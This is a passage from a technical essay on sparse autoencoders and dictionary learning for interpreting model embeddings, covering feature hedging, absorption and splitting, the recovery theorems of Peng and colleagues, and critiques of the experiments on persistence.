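Zhao and colleagues recommend learning all the directions from data. This removes the mismatch with a word list, but the analyst then needs the identification assumptions that a fixed vocabulary avoided, and has to name the directions afterwards. A compromise is to start from the word vectors and adjust them. Nichols, Oh and Willett (2014) alternate between fitting sparse loadings and re-estimating the atoms in *Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search*. Their algorithm outperformed the best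 method then available on signals made of tones, which remain tones when their frequencies change slightly. A word vector that moves freely to fit image embeddings may stop representing its word.

GRACE limits this movement by rotating all the word vectors together. The rotation keeps the inner products between words unchanged, so it can correct an error that all the words share but not one badly placed word, and it cannot supply a missing one.

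A larger vocabulary helps most when it contains the missing concept. In the example, adding a word for c₃ itself removes both the error and the leak, at least when the loadings are unique. Gentile and colleagues point out that in content filtering, an analyst can identify and suppress CLIP's directions for nudity and violence only if the word list includes such concepts.

More words also make it harder to choose between similar ones. *Compressive Parameter Estimation*, Chi and Pezeshki's (2014) slides on sparse recovery, shows a similar trade-off for two tones at 0.50 and 0.52 hertz, estimated from 25 samples. With a grid of candidate frequencies twice as fine as the standard one, most of the error was bias, because the true frequencies lay between grid points. With a grid nine times as fine, most of it was variance, because noise changed which neighbouring frequencies the method selected.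 Finer grids came closer to the theoretical optimum when noise was high but fell further short of it when noise was low.

For tones, the slides describe a method that avoids the grid by searching over all frequencies. Given enough noiseless samples and well-separated frequencies, it recovers the tones exactly with high probability. It works because a formula gives the atom for every possible frequency. No such formula is known for concepts, so an analyst must learn new directions from data to search beyond the words on the list.

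## What happens when a learned dictionary is too small or wrongly sparse

A learned dictionary can also have fewer atoms than there are concepts. Its atoms may then tilt towards the missing concepts, because training can change their directions. When a fixed vocabulary lacks a concept, only the loadings change. Learned atoms are similarly distorted when a dictionary has enough of them but uses the wrong number per input.

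### One atom for two concepts

Suppose the only concepts are "dog" and "dachshund", with perpendicular directions c₁ and c₂ of length one. Every loading is 0 or 1, and "dachshund" never occurs without "dog". The dictionary has a single atom of length one,

a = cos θ c₁ + sin θ c₂,

and rebuilds an embedding e as (a·e)a. At θ = 0, the atom is exactly the dog direction. The squared error is ‖e‖² − (a·e)², which equals sin²θ for other dogs (e = c₁) and 1 − sin 2θ for dachshunds (e = c₁ + c₂). If a share p of the inputs shows other dogs and a share q shows dachshunds, the expected error is

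p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ).

The slope of the error at θ = 0 is −2q, so tilting the atom slightly towards "dachshund" always reduces the error. The error is smallest where tan 2θ = 2q/p. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the best atom lies 17 degrees from the dog direction, and the error falls from 0.10 to 0.07. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the angle is 40 degrees.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this effect hedging and plot the error for the same two cases. Adding a sparsity penalty barely moved the minimum, because the tilted atom is active on the same inputs as the correct one.

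They also trained SAEs with one atom on synthetic embeddings in which the first concept appeared in 25 percent of inputs. They varied how the second concept depended on the first:

| Relation between the concepts | Second concept, given the first | Second concept, without the first | What the atom learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first concept only |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
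| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The same, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

In the parent–child case, the atom's component along the second concept was about a quarter of its component along the first. The formula above gives 0.24.

The signs in the table match the omitted-variable bias in group means. If the atom's loading were exactly 1 when the first concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the lowest-error direction would be the group-mean direction, c₁ plus c₂ times the difference between the two percentages. The offset b would absorb the rest. In the independent case, the trained SAE's offset contained the second concept at a strength of 0.2.

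A sparsity penalty can prevent positive mixing between merely correlated concepts, because an atom that includes some of the second concept also activates when that concept occurs alone, which increases the penalty. Negative mixing causes no such extra activation, and strengthening the penalty did not remove it. Adding a second atom removed the mixing for both positively and negatively correlated concepts.

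### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by enlarging trained SAEs. They added 64 atoms to an SAE and trained it on another 250 million tokens, and gave an unenlarged copy the same extra training. If an old atom had contained part of a concept that a new atom now represents, the old atom should lose that part. They measured how far the old atoms in the two versions differed along the new atoms, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

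The SAEs tested on Gemma-2-2B had 128 to 65,536 atoms. The measure was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 atoms or fewer, and it did not reach zero at any size. Part of this trend arises because the measure averages over all the old atoms, and 64 new atoms enlarge the smallest SAE by half but the largest by only 0.1 percent. Random directions may also be too weak a baseline, since trained atoms tend to lie along directions in which embeddings vary, and most differences between two training runs would too.

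In one example, the researchers added one atom to an SAE with 8,192 atoms, and the new atom responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old atom whose component along the new atom's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in links to style sheets and other files. The style sheet concept is roughly a child of the "rel" concept, as in the dachshund example.

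### Too few or too many active atoms

An SAE can mix concepts even if it has an atom for each of them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated embeddings from five perpendicular concepts, each present in 40 percent of inputs, so two were present on average. One concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active atoms learned all five directions. When the average was 1.8, the atoms for the other four concepts each took on some of the correlated concept's direction, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlation was −0.4, they took on a negative amount of it.

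Their proof for a TopK SAE considers an input that contains concepts i and j, with loadings zᵢ and zⱼ, when the limit on active atoms leaves out atom j. With the true dictionary, the squared error from concept j is zⱼ². Now tilt atom i to (cᵢ + εcⱼ)/√(1 + ε²). The error becomes

(zⱼ − εzᵢ)²/(1 + ε²),

which is lower by about 2εzᵢzⱼ for small ε. On inputs where the tilt does harm, the added error is only of order ε². So if the limit ever excludes a concept that is present, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error.

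However, the proof predicts positive mixing whatever the correlation, whereas the experiments found negative mixing for negatively correlated concepts and none for uncorrelated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the correlation determines the sign of the average of zᵢzⱼ, but both loadings are positive, so the average is always positive. The mismatch probably arises because the proof assumes an SAE without an offset. An offset can absorb the average contribution of an excluded concept, leaving only the part that varies with the other concepts.

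In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average. An SAE with 5 active atoms had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary with the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which in this case would have led them to prefer the wrong dictionary. With 18 active atoms, the SAE also mixed concepts, but many of its atoms were still correct. Training found the correct dictionary when the number of active atoms started too high and was gradually reduced to 11, but left many atoms wrong when the number started too low and was increased.

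Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the sparsity that gives the lowest average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms, which can be calculated without knowing the concepts. Suppose the true directions are perpendicular, and two atoms contain amounts γ₁ and γ₂ of the same additional concept. Their cosine is then γ₁γ₂ instead of 0, so mixing raises the average. In the test with 50 concepts, the average was lowest at the correct sparsity. It was still roughly lowest there when the researchers put the concepts in 40 dimensions, where they could not all be perpendicular. But the true directions of related concepts may be far from perpendicular, and a dictionary with atoms closer to perpendicular would then score better than the correct one.

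For SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine rose sharply below about 200 active atoms. Classifiers that used a few SAE atoms also performed best at around 200. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100. Above 200, the average cosine sometimes barely changed, so the researchers recommend it mainly for detecting when too few atoms are active. One sparsity level may not suit every atom. At 750 active atoms on Gemma, some atoms seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed.

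The best sparsity also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 25 atoms for the 50 concepts, the average cosine was lowest near 7.6 active atoms, which is how many of the 25 most common concepts were present on average. Even then, the atoms contained parts of the other 25 concepts, so correcting the sparsity reduced the mixing but did not remove the hedging.

### Splitting and absorption

A parent concept can also disappear when an SAE gains atoms. In feature splitting, several specific atoms in a larger SAE replace one general atom from a smaller one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation atom that splits into atoms for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation as a whole. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case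 where the specific atoms activate on nearly disjoint sets of inputs whose union is approximately the set that activates the general atom.

In feature absorption, the general atom remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. An atom for words starting with S, for instance, may not activate on "short" because a more specific atom does instead. In the dog example, a dictionary with the atoms c₁ and (c₁ + c₂)/√2 can represent a dachshund with the second atom alone, at a loading of 1.41. The true directions would require two atoms with a total loading of 2. Both reconstructions are perfect, so a sparsity penalty favours the combined atom. The "dog" atom then activates only on dogs that are not dachshunds. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

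| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What drives it | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Atoms for the two concepts | One | Two |
| Relation it requires | Any correlation | Parent and child |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their smaller nested parts have no specific atoms to fill gaps in the general ones. But a small part is an undersized dictionary, so it hedges more. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting the training weight on the small part's error could make absorption and hedging nearly cancel for a parent with three equally common children. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

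Researchers usually measure splitting and absorption with the first letters of words. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the procedure, which Chanin and others introduced in 2024. Researchers find the atoms that best predict a letter and count absorption when a linear probe detects the letter but these atoms do not. They count splitting when adding another atom improves the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases detected. The test requires a label for the parent concept and assumes the network represents first letters as concepts.

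Trained SAEs do not always reach the solutions these arguments describe. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU SAEs on synthetic data with 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, varying the share of concepts in parent–child pairs up to 100%. The theory for two nested concepts predicts merged atoms, but none of the SAEs contained one by the study's criterion. None recovered the full dictionary either, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The SAEs activated 12 to 28 times as many atoms as there were concepts present. The sparsity penalties were evidently too weak to force a sparse solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about SAEs with a hard limit on active atoms. It does show that the absence of merged atoms is not evidence of a correct dictionary.

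### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues prove that an undersized dictionary can come close to the most common concepts, although these earlier results suggest it would contain little except mixtures. Unlike their uniqueness theorem, this recovery principle applies even when the dictionary is too small and leaves some error.

It requires a regular distribution of inputs, which means that:

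- Every input contains exactly s concepts.
- Among the inputs that contain any given concept, at least a share ρ lacks any other given concept.
- For every combination of concepts that occurs, the loadings lie between 0 and 1, and their joint probability density stays between two positive constants. The loadings therefore vary freely instead of always taking the same values.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain concept i, and let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all concepts except the m most common. A dictionary with m atoms recovers concept i if

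pᵢ ≥ hT(m),

where h is a constant. Recovery means that some atom has a cosine above a chosen level η with the concept's direction, and that a threshold on the atom's loading detects the concept with an F1 score above η. The constant depends on η, s, ρ and the other assumptions, but not on m or on the total number of concepts. The dictionary does not have to be optimal. It must use at most s atoms per input, satisfy the lower half of restricted isometry, and have an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

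The proof starts from a dictionary that contains only the true directions of the m most common concepts. Its expected squared error is at most sT(m), so the error of any near-optimal dictionary is at most a constant times sT(m). If concept i is much more common than the omitted concepts combined, a near-optimal dictionary must accurately reconstruct most combinations that include i.

The hardest step is showing that one combination of concepts can't be divided among many different sets of atoms, each covering only part of it. Restricted isometry limits how abruptly the loadings can change between nearby embeddings, so a single set of atoms must cover a whole region. The span of that set then nearly equals the span of the true directions. As in the uniqueness proof, intersecting the spans of different combinations isolates each concept.

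### The guarantee for a power law

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common concept is a/i² for some constant a. The total frequency of the omitted concepts is then

T(m) = a/(m + 1)² + a/(m + 2)² + … ≈ a/m.

The condition becomes a/i² ≥ ha/m, or

i ≤ √(m/h).

If h were 1, a dictionary with 4,096 atoms would be guaranteed to recover the 64 most common concepts, and one with 131,072 atoms the 362 most common. With h = 4, these numbers would halve. Doubling the number of guaranteed concepts takes four times as many atoms, so that number shrinks relative to the size of the dictionary as the dictionary grows.

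The formula cannot hold for the most common concepts if several concepts are present at once. The frequencies add up to s, so with s = 2 the first concept would need a frequency of about 1.2, but a frequency cannot exceed 1. However, the scale a cancels, and the calculation still works for the rarer concepts.

The main difficulty is that h exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ when calculated from the proof's definitions with s = 32, the sparsity of the smaller SAEs in the paper's experiments. With a constant this large, the theorem does not guarantee recovery of even one concept under this power law at any practical size. The smallest constant that would work may be far lower, and Peng and colleagues report that SAEs in simulations recovered a much larger share of concepts than the bound suggests. They call for stronger versions of the theorem.

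### Parents and children

"Dog" and "dachshund" violate the second condition of regularity, because no input contains "dachshund" without "dog". A separate theorem covers families of one parent concept and two child concepts. It requires that whenever a parent is present, exactly one of its children is too, and that each child occurs in at least a fixed share of those cases. Parents must also occur without one another, and all the loadings must vary freely.

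Each family needs three atoms, so a dictionary with m atoms has room for about m/3 families. It recovers all three concepts of a family if the parent's frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all parents outside the m/3 most common. In this theorem, "recovers" means only that the atoms are active on the right inputs. Their directions can still be wrong, just as the dachshund direction can be wrong even in an exact dictionary.

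Peng and colleagues also describe what happens as the number of atoms available to one family grows. Take "pet" as the parent and "dog" and "cat" as its children:

1. With one atom, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat". The atom responds to every pet, as a hedged atom does.
2. With two atoms, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". Neither responds to all pets, so the parent has split.
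3. With three atoms, each concept can have its own.

A parent concept should therefore disappear in medium-sized dictionaries and return in larger ones. But a tight limit on active atoms can also favour the second solution, because that solution describes each pet with one atom instead of two.

### Tests on two embedding models

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million text embeddings from each of two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The SAEs had 512 to 131,072 atoms, and the number of active atoms rose with size from 32 to 128. The researchers matched atoms one to one between dictionaries and counted pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

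Of the 4,096 atoms in one Gemini SAE, 72.6 percent had a match in all five larger SAEs, compared with 69.4 percent for Nemotron. When the smaller SAEs used 128 active atoms, as the largest did, these shares fell to 58.7 percent for Gemini and 63.6 percent for Nemotron. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that smaller dictionaries need fewer active atoms.

Some atoms lack a match because of random variation between training runs. Two Gemini SAEs with 4,096 atoms that differed only in their random seed matched on 87.0 percent of atoms. At 32,768 atoms, agreement between seeds was only 54.5 percent, while 48.5 percent of atoms persisted in both larger dictionaries. At that size, changing only the seed eliminated almost as many matches as enlarging the dictionary.

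The researchers then compared SAEs with 16,384 atoms trained on different collections of text, some drawing on Wikipedia and some not. Between 26 and 59 percent of the SAE directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent of principal components, for which the median was 1 percent. More common atoms were more likely to match across collections and to persist across sizes, as the theory predicts. We would expect some of this regardless of the theory, because an SAE has more examples of common patterns to learn from.

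The tests on hierarchies used the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, the best single atom and threshold were chosen on half of the data, and F1 was measured on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. Some of the improvement could come from having more atoms to choose from. For cities, the embedded text also had to include a question about which continent the city was in, because otherwise no SAE detected continents reliably.

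A parent can disappear and reappear, as with words starting with "a". The table groups these words by their first two letters and gives the share that activated the main atom for "a" in Gemini SAEs.

| Atoms in the SAE | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 atoms, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" responded to most of those words in place of the general atom, and each still contained part of the direction for "a". In the largest SAE, the general atom responded to nearly all the words again. But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use 128 active atoms, so in this case the limit on active atoms probably caused it more than the size of the dictionary did.

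Sparsity is hard to set for small dictionaries. Allowing 128 active atoms restored the parent "a" but made the atoms less persistent overall. A single limit on active atoms may be too low for some concepts and too high for others, as it seemed to be on Gemma-2-2B.

### How hedging and recovery can both be right

The two accounts differ less than their conclusions suggest, because recovery requires only a cosine above η, which a hedged atom can reach. In the one-atom example, "dog" has frequency p + q and the omitted "dachshund" has frequency q. When q is small, the angle between the atom and the dog direction is about q/p radians. "Dog" must be about 3.7 times as common as "dachshund" for a cosine of 0.95, and about 7.9 times as common for 0.99. These ratios play the role of h. In the parent–child experiment, "dog" would be five times as common, so the formula gives a cosine of 0.97. Chanin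 and colleagues would call that atom hedged, and Peng and colleagues would count it as recovered at η = 0.95.

The concepts omitted from a real network's dictionary could easily be more common in total than any single concept, even if each is rare. The recovery principle describes what happens when T(m) is small, so it may not apply to such a network. The experiments on hedging show what can happen when T(m) is larger.

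Correlation matters in both accounts. Regularity allows concepts to be correlated as long as each sometimes occurs without the other. As ρ shrinks, the constant h in the proof grows, so a concept must be more common for its recovery to be guaranteed. Only the rules for parents and children allow ρ to be zero in one direction.

Whether a single atom can reproduce two concepts also depends on how their loadings vary. In the hedging experiments with one atom, every concept had a loading of exactly 1 when present, so the embedding of a dachshund was always c₁ + c₂, which a single combined atom reproduces perfectly. If the loadings of "dog" and "dachshund" vary independently, the embeddings fill part of a plane, and no single atom can reproduce them all. The recovery principle assumes this kind of variation. The assumption probably holds for concepts that come in degrees but not for yes-or-no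 concepts such as the first letter of a word.

Finally, the recovery principle assumes that the analyst has set the limit on active atoms to the true number, s. *Sparse but Wrong* shows what can happen when the limit differs from s. The value of s is unknown for both embedding models, and Peng and colleagues chose their limits without estimating it, although their simulations tolerated some error.

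### Persistence as evidence for real concepts

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, larger SAEs kept about as many broadly active atoms as smaller ones and added many rarer ones. This persistence supports the atomic theory because some alternatives predict less of it. If an SAE merely divided the embeddings into ever finer groups, its broadly active atoms should disappear as it grows. Peng and colleagues found that pattern with k-means, a standard clustering method, whose clusters all shrank as their number increased.

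However, the match criterion is loose. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them. So an atom for "dog" in a small SAE would match an atom for "dog plus dachshund" in a larger one. The researchers also matched the small dictionary with each larger one separately, so an atom's partners in two larger dictionaries could be perpendicular to each other.

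Mixtures can also persist, because every SAE can learn the same combined direction for concepts that occur together. Training on different texts is a stronger test, but "dog" and "dachshund" are correlated to much the same degree in any collection. The analysis of splitting has a related weakness, because it treats the atoms of the largest SAE as stand-ins for the true concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier work in which the atoms of large SAEs were often approximately sparse mixtures of a smaller set of directions.

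The observed persistence is also a weak test of the theorem, because with a constant above 10³⁰⁰⁰ the theorem would have been compatible with no persistence at all. The return of the parent "a" is a more specific prediction, but it also depended on the choice of sparsity. A stricter control would be to train SAEs of every size on artificial embeddings that have the same covariance as the real ones but no sparse structure. If 70 percent of directions persisted there too, persistence would not be evidence for atomic concepts.
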